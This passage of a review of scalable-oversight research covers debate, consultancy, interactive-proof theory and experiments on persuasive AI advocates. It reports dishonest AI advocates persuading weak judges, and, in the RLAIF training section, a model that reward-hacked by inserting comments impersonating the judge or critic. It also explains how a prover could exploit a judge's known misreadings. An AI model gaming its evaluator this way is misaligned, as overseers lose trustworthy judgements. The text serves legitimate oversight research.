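Replies can also make a weak judge's task harder. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models answer multiple-choice questions independently, and kept 620 cases where exactly one was right. The questions came from two graduate-level collections and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. The advocates were GPT-4o paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 paired with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

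In debate, each advocate defended its original answer to the end. In joint resolution, the two advocates looked for the premise or step on which they disagreed. After each exchange, each could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and they stopped when they agreed or after five turns. In double consultancy, each advocate wrote five turns of argument without seeing the other's.

| Method | Average accuracy |
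|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Joint resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate advocate alone | 64.6% |

Most of debate's large apparent improvement over the judge alone comes from narrowing the options to two. One of the two advocates was always right, so tossing a coin between their answers would have scored 50%. The debates gave these judges no visible benefit beyond showing them which two answers to consider.

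Debate also did worse than double consultancy in eight of the twelve combinations of advocates, judge and question set. This comparison is a cleaner test of letting the advocates respond to each other than the one with trained debaters, because the same models argued in both formats without special training. With weak judges on hard questions, debate did about eight points worse on average. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the long interaction may have overloaded the judges on the hardest questions.

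Joint resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations, but mostly because the advocates in effect made the decision for the judge. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the advocates had agreed on the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advocates are broadly reliable, but warn of an "agreement trap" in which both settle on the same wrong answer.

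Joint resolution's advantage over debate also disappeared with better judges. For GPT-4o and Claude, joint resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed it by about three points with stronger ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude started with the right answer to 63.6% of the disputed questions. After Claude and GPT-4o discussed them, GPT-4o-mini was right on only 38.6%, compared with 58.0% when it read their independent cases.

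## What interactive proofs say about one prover and several

In the experiments so far, letting advocates answer each other has usually added little to what the judge learns from two separate cases. Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve or check, has examples where an opponent's reply helps the judge more than a thousand of the judge's own checks. It also has ways to catch a liar without an opponent, but they require things that a consultancy judge doesn't have.

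### Completeness and soundness

An interactive proof is an exchange between a prover, who may have unlimited computing power and may lie, and a verifier, who has limited computing power and follows fixed rules. The prover corresponds to the advocate and the verifier to the judge. The prover makes a claim, and the verifier asks questions, usually with some random choices, then accepts or rejects the claim. An exchange counts as a proof only if it has two properties:

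- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover who follows the rules can get the verifier to accept it, with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with low probability.

In consultancy, completeness would mean that judges believe nearly all honest consultants (*h* close to 1), and soundness that they believe almost no dishonest ones (*d* close to 0). With *h* at about 0.88 and *d* at 0.40, the judges of human consultants in the 2023 experiment came close to completeness but not to soundness. Soundness has to hold for every false claim and for the most skilful liar possible. Even GPT-4's *d* of 0.13 doesn't meet that standard, because it only measures how one clumsy liar did on a sample of questions.

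A verifier can usually shrink the remaining error by repeating the test with fresh random questions. A false claim that passes one third of the time will then pass ten times in a row about once in 59,000 attempts. Repetition doesn't help a consultancy judge in the same way, because a consultant who left out the stolen car once can leave it out every time.

### How much each arrangement can prove

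Complexity theorists compare arrangements by which yes-or-no questions each one lets a verifier settle. The verifier must work in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In the table, each class contains all the classes above it.

| Who appears before the verifier | Questions the verifier can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Those the verifier can solve quickly alone | P |
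| One prover with a written proof | Those with a short proof that is quick to check | NP |
| One prover facing random questions | Those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes | IP = PSPACE |
| Two opposed provers who see every message | The same | PSPACE |
| Two opposed provers who exchange private messages with the verifier | Those a computer can solve in exponential time | EXP |
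| Several cooperating provers, kept apart | Those with a proof that may be exponentially long | MIP = NEXP |

Irving and colleagues used some of these classes to argue for debate. They likened a person rating a single system's answers to a verifier checking a written proof, which covers problems in NP, and showed that debate with a polynomial-time judge covers problems in PSPACE. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. They called the comparison an analogy and didn't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

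A lone prover who can predict the verifier's questions can't get beyond NP, because the prover could write out all the answers in advance, and the exchange is then no better than a written proof. If the questions are random, a lone prover can establish anything in PSPACE, as Adi Shamir proved in a paper published in 1992. In principle, then, one prover under random questioning can establish as much as two opposed provers who see each other's messages.

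The result for several provers, MIP = NEXP, doesn't support debate either, because those provers all want the verifier to accept the same claim and nobody argues against it. They are useful because the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers, as detectives do with two suspects. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) notes that if the provers can all see every message, they are no more useful than one. The nearest equivalent in consultancy is to put the same question to a second copy of the consultant that hasn't seen the first reply.

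Private messages can also make opposed provers more useful. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) describes this result for refereed games, in which each prover sees only its own exchange with the verifier. With enough rounds, these games can decide every problem in EXP, but with only two turns they can decide only problems in PSPACE. In the human and model debates, the advocates could read each other's arguments, so PSPACE is the closer comparison.

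### A false total among a million entries

Two arrangements in the same class can make very different demands on the judge. Suppose an archive contains 1,048,576 (2²⁰) numbers. Their true total is 4,999,999, but advocate A claims it is 5,000,000. The judge can look up any entry and trust it, but doesn't have time to read them all.

In a debate, advocate B has also read the archive. The judge asks A for the totals of the first and second halves. These must add up to 5,000,000, so at least one is false, and B points to a false one. A must then split that half's total in the same way, and B again points to a false part. After 20 splits, they disagree about a single entry. The judge looks it up and finds that A is wrong. Irving and colleagues described this method for counting prime numbers.

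The judge has checked 20 additions and read one entry. An honest A would also have been safe, because all of its subtotals would have been correct and the last entry would have matched its claim whichever halves B challenged.

Without B, the judge doesn't know which half to pursue. Suppose A supplies a copy of the archive with one entry raised by 1, so that the copy adds up to 5,000,000. If the judge compares 1,000 random entries with the originals, the chance of finding the altered one is 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.1%. For a 50% chance, the judge would have to compare half the archive.

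Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a much better way to question a lone prover, the sum-check protocol, which they published in 1990. The judge again asks for the totals of the two halves, *S*₀ and *S*₁, and checks that they add up to the claimed total. Instead of choosing a half, the judge picks a random number *r* and combines them:

new total = (1 − *r*)*S*₀ + *rS*₁.

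This is now a claim about an archive half as long, in which each entry combines two of the original entries in the same proportions. The judge repeats the process with a new random number each time until only one value is left.

A small archive shows why this catches a lie. Suppose the entries are 3, 1, 4 and 2, which add up to 10, but A claims 11 and gives 4 and 7 as the totals of the two halves. The second should be 6. If the judge picks *r* = 5, the new total is −4 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 19. The true new entries are −4 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 8 and −4 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 6, which add up to 14. A's total is therefore still false, and A has to split 19 into two parts, say 8 and 11. If the judge next picks *r* = 3, A's claim becomes −2 × 8 + 3 × 11 = 17, while the true value is −2 × 8 + 3 × 6 = 2.

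A can escape detection only if a random number *r* makes a false total match the true one, and at most one value of *r* does so in each round. The full protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime *p*, so *r* can be any of *p* values. For the archive of 1,048,576 entries, A's chance of escaping is at most 20/*p*, by the general bound in *Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023). If *p* is 2⁶¹ − 1, that is less than one in 10¹⁷.

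To catch A, though, the judge has to know that the final value should be 2. In the small archive,

2 = 8 × 3 − 12 × 1 − 10 × 4 + 15 × 2,

so every entry contributes to it. *Streaming Verification in Data Analysis* (2015) states the general requirement, which is that the verifier must have some way of evaluating the data at a random point. A computer can do this in one pass over the data while storing only a few numbers, as *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011) explains. For a plain total there would be no reason to bother, because a judge who can process every entry could simply add them up.

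Sum-check is useful for harder calculations and for cases where a short formula generates the entries. With such a formula, the judge can plug in the random numbers without looking at the entries. This lets a single prover convince the judge of any true statement in PSPACE, but it also makes the result hard to apply to human judgement. A reader can say whether clause 12 of a contract is fair, but has no opinion about a mixture of minus four parts clause 12 and five parts clause 30.

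### Debate about human judgements

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed tasks that depend on human judgement. They model such a task as a long computation that sometimes asks a person a question. The person is a black box, or oracle, who gives answers but has no known formula. They point out that IP = PSPACE fails when computations can consult an oracle. The halving debate still works, because the judge only has to look up a real entry.

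Another weakness of the 2018 theory was that it allowed debaters unlimited computing power. An honest debater might have needed an exponential number of steps to win, which no real system could carry out. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater can win with only slightly more work than the task itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge does much less work than either debater.

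In the simplest version, A writes out every step of the computation, B points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task is to write a contract, a person may have to read only a few sentences, however long the contract is. The paper also lets the judge question separate copies of each debater. In theory, this lets debate reach NEXP, the same class that cooperating provers reach when they cannot communicate with each other.

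The paper also has a version for judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If B objects, raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of ratings needed grows with *K*², where *K* measures how much the final answer can change when the probabilities of the individual judgements change slightly. It doesn't depend directly on the length of the task, but for a task with *T* steps, *K* can be as large as *T* in the worst case. The method saves work only if *K* is well below √*T*.

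Even a fixed number can be very large. With *K* = 1, the protocol's sample size is about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving how the number of ratings grows, and a working version could presumably use far fewer. But the theorem alone doesn't show that the method would need few enough to be practical.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work differently, by counting the bits the judge has to read when judgements don't vary. If a computation uses *s* basic logic operations, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough, or 23 for 1,048,576 operations. Most of those bits give the location of the alleged error. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, so with a million input bits any method needs at least about 20. These figures leave out the debaters'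 work, and their transcript can be enormous.

### Doing without the opponent

Debate is this efficient because it assumes that one debater will tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that developers may not be able to count on this, or on the two models being equally capable. They look for ways to check a single prover on tasks that involve a black box such as human judgement.

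No efficient method can work for every task of this kind. If a single wrong judgement could change the result, as in the archive with one altered entry, a lone prover can lie about just that judgement, and the judge has to check nearly all of them to find the lie. Chen and colleagues therefore focus on robust tasks, where the result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong.

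Suppose the entries in the archive are yes-or-no judgements, 60% of them are "yes", and the question is whether "yes" has a majority. To make the answer "no", A has to alter at least 10% of the entries. A judge who compares 50 random entries with the originals will find an altered entry 99.5% of the time. The judge must make A commit to a complete copy before choosing which entries to check, so that A can't adjust the copy to fit. Chen and colleagues use cryptography or mathematical checksums for this.

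Many important tasks aren't robust. Chen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract, which a single bad passage can make unacceptable. They suggest that asking several people and taking the majority answer may make a task robust. That reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't solve the problem of a single bad passage.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and nine people judge each one. A prover can hide a bad passage by misreporting five judgements. The judge would have to check more than 4,000 of the 9,000 judgements for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five misreports. Having one person read every passage would take only 1,000 judgements.

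Chen and colleagues also consider a black box whose answers follow a simple polynomial. The judge then needs to consult the box only once, at a random point, for much the same reason that sum-check works. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgement.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the checks on robust tasks more efficient by letting the judge rewind the AI model, which can't be done with a person. The judge saves a snapshot of the model, asks a question, and restores the snapshot before asking another, so the model's answer to one question can't depend on the others. This guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't reset. Participants in the 2022 experiment with an AI assistant did something similar when they reset the conversation to look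 for inconsistent answers.

The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A weak classifier looked at up to 67 million small samples of an image and voted on whether it showed a particular digit. The judge typically needed only about 76 of those votes to check the majority, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. The votes were lopsided enough that a liar would have had to alter roughly 30% of them. The researchers had selected images for which the majority was correct and fairly secure, so the experiment shows that the method is efficient on robust tasks but doesn't show how common those tasks are.

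In both of these proposals, a computer program does the checking and human judgements define what is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the human the verifier, who may carry out a check badly. If a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability *q*, and the person executes the check correctly with probability *c*, then

chance that a false claim passes ≤ 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

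The person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if one fails.

The paper's main example is a conference schedule that, according to a language model, has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker, and checks them at random. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule fails one, each check has a 1% chance of finding the failure. Even if the organizer never made a mistake, it would take 299 random checks to get the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so it would be easier to go through the list of 100 once.

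Long reviews also increase the risk of rejecting a true claim. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, the required number of checks rises to 302, and a good schedule is guaranteed only about a 5% chance of passing them all.

The approach works much better when each check is likely to expose a false claim. To check a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the equation by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time. In the paper's example, a person using five such checks accepts a wrong product less than 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. A person who spends the same total effort doing the whole multiplication accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time.

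These percentages depend on assumptions about how difficult people would find each calculation. If the direct multiplication were half as difficult as assumed, it would also meet the paper's targets. The paper's simulations involved no people, so the assumptions remain untested.

### Why free-text arguments are harder to check

When A gives a false total for the archive, the rules force A to give a false subtotal, and eventually a false entry. But an argument about a story doesn't have to contain a false statement that the judge can look up. Checking the quotations in the Pashkov session one by one would have confirmed that they were genuine, but not that they supported the consultant's answer.

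An opponent can sometimes turn this kind of dispute into a question the judge can look up, as one did by quoting the passage about the invoice in the stolen car. But sometimes both sides agree on the quotations and disagree about what they mean. The judge then has to weigh two interpretations, and no rule guarantees that the true one will look better.

A consultancy judge also doesn't know how likely a question is to expose a lie. In the schedule example, the organizer can calculate how much evidence each passed check provides. A judge who asks a consultant why Pashkov sold the ammunition may get a plausible reply, but can't tell how often a liar would have given one too. For this reason, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* doesn't count answers to requests for clarification as evidence.

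Theoretical verifiers also don't make mistakes that a prover can exploit. In the halving debate, the verdict depends on the judge reading one entry correctly. Suppose the judge always misreads one entry in the archive, and A knows which one and what the judge will see there. A can give true subtotals everywhere else and put the whole false difference in that entry. B has no other false statement to challenge, so the debate leads to the judge's mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed for random disagreement between raters in their 2023 paper, but left open whether debate could work when human judgement is wrong about some set of questions.

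The debaters must also meet demanding conditions. The honest debater must be able to find the false step, which a dishonest opponent can make extremely difficult by obfuscating the argument. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training against the judge has converged. Most experiments, including theirs, have used models that hadn't been trained to debate.

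Michael and colleagues gave up some of the theory's power to make free-text debate workable. Their judges report probabilities, so a judge who can't follow a dispute can stay near 50%. At worst, judges would settle only the debates in which one side offers positive proof, and remain unsure about the rest. That is still useful if judges know when to be unsure, but even in human debates, the most confident judges were overconfident.

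## What happens as advocates grow more persuasive

Future AI systems will probably argue better than the ones in these experiments, so it matters whether judges become more or less accurate as advocates improve. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive advocates made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. The drop in consultancy has a simple explanation that should apply widely, but the gain in debate is less certain because other experiments found a smaller gain or none.

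### Selecting arguments instead of training the advocate

The direct way to make an advocate more persuasive is to train it with a reward each time the judge picks its answer. Training is expensive, though, and small attempts may achieve little. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on winning arguments from human debates, but they had to shorten the stories to fit, and the model remained less persuasive than Claude 2.0. They also added example debates to Claude 2.1's instructions. Eight examples made it slightly more persuasive, but 32 made it less persuasive than with none.

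Best-of-N sampling worked much better. It can stand in for training because both methods favour arguments that win the judge's approval, and neither requires anyone to know which answer is true. In each round of a debate, the steps were:

1. The debater writes N arguments for its assigned answer.
2. A program marks which quotations really appear in the story.
3. A scoring model that hasn't read the story sees each argument next to a stand-in for the opponent's: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
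4. The program keeps the argument that makes the scoring model most confident in the debater's answer.

In critique-and-refinement, the debater drafts an argument, and a critic that has read the story suggests several changes, such as replacing a repeated quotation. A scoring model picks the most helpful suggestion, and the debater rewrites the argument to follow it. Researchers can also generate several rewrites and keep the most persuasive one.

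There is a limit to how far best-of-N can change what a model writes. Rank all the arguments the model might write by score, and let *u* be the share that score below a given one. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between *u* = 0 and *u* = 1. Keeping the best of N drafts makes an argument at rank *u* more or less likely by a factor of N*u*ᴺ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that factor, taken over the arguments that win, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The average of ln *u* for the best of N drafts is −1/N, so

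divergence ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The bound is exact if no arguments tie. At N = 16 it is 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the winning arguments are typically about six times as likely as they were before selection. At N = 4 it is only 0.64 nats. Unlike training, best-of-N selection cannot make any argument more than N times as likely, so a tactic that appears in one draft in a thousand will appear in at most 1.6% of the arguments that best-of-16 selects.

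### Win rates and Elo ratings

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap sides on every question and averaged the results. A debater is more persuasive than its opponent if its average win rate is above 50%.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, put many debaters on one scale. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, then

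predicted win rate of debater 1 = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The researchers chose the ratings that best matched the win rates they observed, and set Claude 2.1 with a single draft at zero. GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141, and GPT-3.5 Turbo with best-of-16 was rated −60. The difference is 201 points, and 10^(−201/400) is about 0.31, so GPT-4 Turbo should win 1/(1 + 0.31), or 76%, of debates between them.

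The researchers also gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. When two copies of the same model debate, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. If *A* is the correct rating minus the incorrect one, then

judge accuracy = 1/(1 + 10^(−*A*/400)).

The judge's accuracy depends on the difference between the two ratings. An advantage of 70 points gives 60% accuracy, and one of 200 points gives 76%. A model could therefore become much more persuasive on both sides without changing the judge's accuracy.

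### Opposite trends in debate and consultancy

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Each debater was GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 or Claude 1.3 with a particular amount of selection or refinement, and each met four opponents on 291 questions. The table gives the win rates from some of the matches and the rating gap that each rate would imply by itself.

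| More persuasive debater | Opponent | Win rate | Implied Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, best of 4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, single draft | 62% | 86 |
| Claude 2.1, best of 8 | Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | 60% | 72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 8 | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 4 with 8 critiques | 57% | 51 |
| Claude 2.1, best of 16 | Claude 2.1, best of 4 | 56% | 39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 8 | 50% | 3 |

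Selecting among drafts worked better than refining them, but GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing from more than eight drafts. The choice of model mattered more than either method. Every version of GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked below every version of the other three models.

Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Copies of each debater then argued against each other on 400 new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as the ratings formula would predict. The trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the same debates, though neither was as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo.

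In consultancy, best-of-N selection raised the win rate of incorrect consultants faster than that of correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell as N increased. With best-of-16, accuracy was 54%, compared with 76% in debate.

The researchers also tested weaker debaters with human judges, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with either Claude 2.1 using best-of-4, rated 79, or the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater rated −60. Over 519 judgements on 32 questions, people were less accurate with either debater than in any experiment with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. The questions differed between experiments, but the results are still useful evidence that better debaters help people too.

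The evidence that Elo ratings measure what persuades people is weaker. The ratings predict that Claude 2.1 would beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 69% of debates, yet human judges did about equally well with both. The ratings are based on model judges' choices, which may differ from people's.

### Why the trends diverge

Part of the fall in consultancy is arithmetic. A consultant's win rate *w* is the average of *h* and *d*, the shares of honest and dishonest consultants the judge believes. Judge accuracy is therefore ½ + *h* − *w*, and since *h* can't exceed 1,

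judge accuracy ≤ 1.5 − *w*.

A consultant who wins 70% of the time limits the judge to 80% accuracy, and one who wins 90% of the time limits the judge to 60%. Debate has no such limit, because two copies of the same model each win half their debates however persuasive they are. Khan and colleagues added a point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy when they fitted a line to their consultancy results. That point is true by definition rather than observed, so the line makes the trend look somewhat better supported than the data alone would.

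The limit doesn't explain why accuracy fell at the lower win rates, where dishonest consultants must have gained more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest start out as poor liars, so selection had more room to improve their dishonest arguments.

Some direct evidence supports this. Models defending a wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to, and selection can discard drafts that do so. The scores of the 16 drafts also varied much more for incorrect debaters. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 drafts is about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, so the side with more variable drafts gains more from selection. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used 145 scenarios, also supports the idea that models argue less well for positions they don't hold.

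But poor lying can't be the whole explanation, because the same models also lied in the debates. Accuracy in debate went up even though selection should have helped the dishonest debater there too, especially since it scored opening arguments against a stand-in instead of a real opponent.

Both trends can appear even if selection helps the honest side more. In a simple example, the judge from earlier believes a lone consultant if the case scores above 0 and picks the higher-scoring case in a debate. The scores vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1.

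| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of honest cases | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Average score of dishonest cases | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Honest consultants believed | 84% | 99% |
| Dishonest consultants believed | 42% | 84% |
| Accuracy in consultancy | 71% | 58% |
| Accuracy in debate | 80% | 86% |

Honest cases gain 1.5 points and dishonest ones 1.2, so debate becomes more accurate. Consultancy becomes less accurate because honest consultants already convinced the judge most of the time, which left their win rate little room to rise. The larger rise in the dishonest consultants' win rate therefore isn't evidence that selection improved their arguments more.

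Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with models trained to be helpful but not honest, which could separate the two explanations. If poor lying is the main cause, selection should help these models' false cases less, because those cases would be better to begin with.

For debate to improve as debaters grow more persuasive, persuasiveness must help them more when they defend the truth than when they defend a falsehood. On the reading task, it probably did so because more persuasive debaters found better evidence. They used more genuine quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to repeat quotations or make them up. A true answer usually has more evidence to find. In Khan and colleagues' review of the human debates that went wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of cases, so a better search of the story could have prevented many of the mistakes.

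### A weaker trend on other tasks

If better quotations explain the trend, it should be weaker when the judge can already see all the evidence. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that it was. They rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one using a single draft and the other using the best of four. The debaters wrote only opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them.

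All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. On tasks with a hidden text, this advantage grew slightly with the debater's rating, and judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the advantage showed no clear trend, and ratings and accuracy varied less between debaters. The judges could answer many of those questions alone, so the choice of debater made less difference. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the earlier result may not carry over well to tasks other than QuALITY.

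Selection had a weaker result still, as choosing the best of four drafts seemed to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since selection is supposed to approximate training.

It is only a mild sign because the test was weak. By the divergence bound, best-of-4 can move a model about a third as far as best-of-16. The scoring also differed, as Gemini 1.5 Pro compared its own drafts with one another, whereas Khan and colleagues usually had the judge model score each draft separately. The drafts that Gemini 1.5 Pro selected may not have been the ones that would persuade a weaker judge.

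The choice of scorer seems to matter. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the scorer with GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, accuracy with a GPT-4 Turbo judge fell. The link between the debaters' ratings and accuracy also weakened, although the researchers had not recalculated the ratings for the new scorer. GPT-4-Base may just have been a bad scorer, since it was heavily biased towards answers in a particular position.

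The original trend may mean that selection improves arguments in general, or only that it picks arguments that work on GPT-4 Turbo in particular. The improvement with other model judges and with people favours the first explanation, but the result with GPT-4-Base suggests that some of the gain depends on matching the scorer to the judge.

There is also some evidence that truth doesn't always have the advantage. Carro and colleagues had panels of model judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of identical models, minority judges who were right gave up their answers more often than minority judges who were wrong adopted the correct one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. This is indirect evidence about debate, because the judges were persuading each other and had no assigned side.

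### Does selection predict training?

Ansh Radhakrishnan compared selection with real training in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Models based on Claude 2 argued about QuALITY passages that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the opponent's. If the judge gave a debater's answer probability *p*, the reward for that argument was

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

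An argument that left the judge 80% confident in its side received a reward of about 1.4, and the opposing argument received −1.4. An extra reward from a separate model that rated the quality of the writing was unnecessary.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N each raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and combining them raised the ratings further. This supports using best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training when measuring persuasiveness, but it doesn't establish whether selection also predicts training's effect on judges.

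Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers as labels. On 500 new questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and to 77.7% after 50. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions. The improvement therefore seems to have come from judging the arguments better rather than from learning to guess without them.

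The 73.1% and 77.7% figures each average over all the debaters, weak and strong. Only the judge changed between them, so the rise isn't evidence that more persuasive debaters help. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between accuracy and the debaters' Elo ratings, and thought the limited ability of the models at the time was a likelier cause than a problem with debate itself. Better debaters also had less room to make a difference, because the judge could guess 67% of these answers correctly without any argument, compared with 48% in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

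Accuracy fell considerably when one debater was much more skilled than the other. The trained judge handled these mismatches better than the untrained one, but still made many more mistakes when the dishonest debater was stronger.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later found that training the advocates improved judges' accuracy in debate but not in consultancy, which was closer to the trend seen with selection.

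### Selection and training with current models

Most of the recent tests of debate, including those by Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues, compare formats without varying how persuasive a given advocate is. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) did vary persuasiveness. The proposer in its experiments wrote its own solution to a problem, so the researchers could measure whether selecting for the judge's approval produced more correct solutions.

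For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That came to more than 52,000 texts per problem and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. This collection let the researchers calculate what would happen if the proposer, the critic or both selected their most persuasive contributions.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone raised the proposer's win rate but made its solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. On visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, so selecting for what persuades a weak judge doesn't always make a lone advocate less accurate. In all the tasks, selecting the most persuasive critiques worked about as well as using ordinary ones.

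The main experiments covered only 28 problems, and the models argued without private reasoning, so a critic sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one. Arcadia Alignment regards success with selection as necessary but not sufficient for successful training. Selection treats each problem separately, while a model in training can learn one trick that fools the judge on many problems.

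Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward, to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they didn't train. In one version, the judge saw only the proposer's solution. In the other, the judge also saw a critique from a second copy of the proposer, whose reward was 1 minus the proposer's.

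The lone proposer became more accurate at first, presumably because solving the problem is one way to win the judge's approval. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%, a much higher rate than best-of-16 could have produced from a trick that was rare to begin with.

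With a critic, the judge's verdicts and the proposer's solutions both stayed accurate for much longer. The solutions' accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the lone proposer and 77.3% for a model rewarded using an answer key. Avoiding the later fall in accuracy matters more than the small two-point gain at the peak, because without an answer key developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

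These results match the predictions from selection experiments on programming problems, where a lone proposer learned to fool the judge and a critic helped prevent it. The two experiments differ on whether the critic also needs to improve. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, and they concluded that both sides had to train together. A proposer that trains for many steps may find ways around a fixed critic that it would never find by choosing among 20 drafts. This explanation is tentative, though, because the experiments used different models and tasks.

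Training may also make rebuttals more useful. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. This judge remained most accurate when the proposer could answer the critic, less accurate when the proposer could not, and least accurate with only the proposer. Rebuttals gave no extra benefit with the stronger judge.

Debate worked in this experiment only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Khan and colleagues had noticed the same weakness when GPT-4 Turbo gave debaters higher Elo ratings for longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words prevented the problem, but short critiques can leave out explanations that the judge needs. They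 think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

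## When the dishonest debater still wins

A debater can win with a false answer because the honest debater argues badly, because the judge makes a mistake, or because the truth is hard to prove to that judge. More skilful debaters and more careful judges should prevent many of these defeats. But when the truth is hard to prove, the dishonest debater may keep winning even if the honest debater and the judge improve.

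### Why honest debaters lost

Michael et al. and Khan et al. labelled the causes of failed debates the same way they labelled those of failed consultancies. There were about 24 failures with human debaters and about 58 with GPT-4 Turbo. A dash again marks a category that a team didn't use.

| Cause of the wrong judgement | Human debaters (2023) | GPT-4 Turbo debaters (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
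| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
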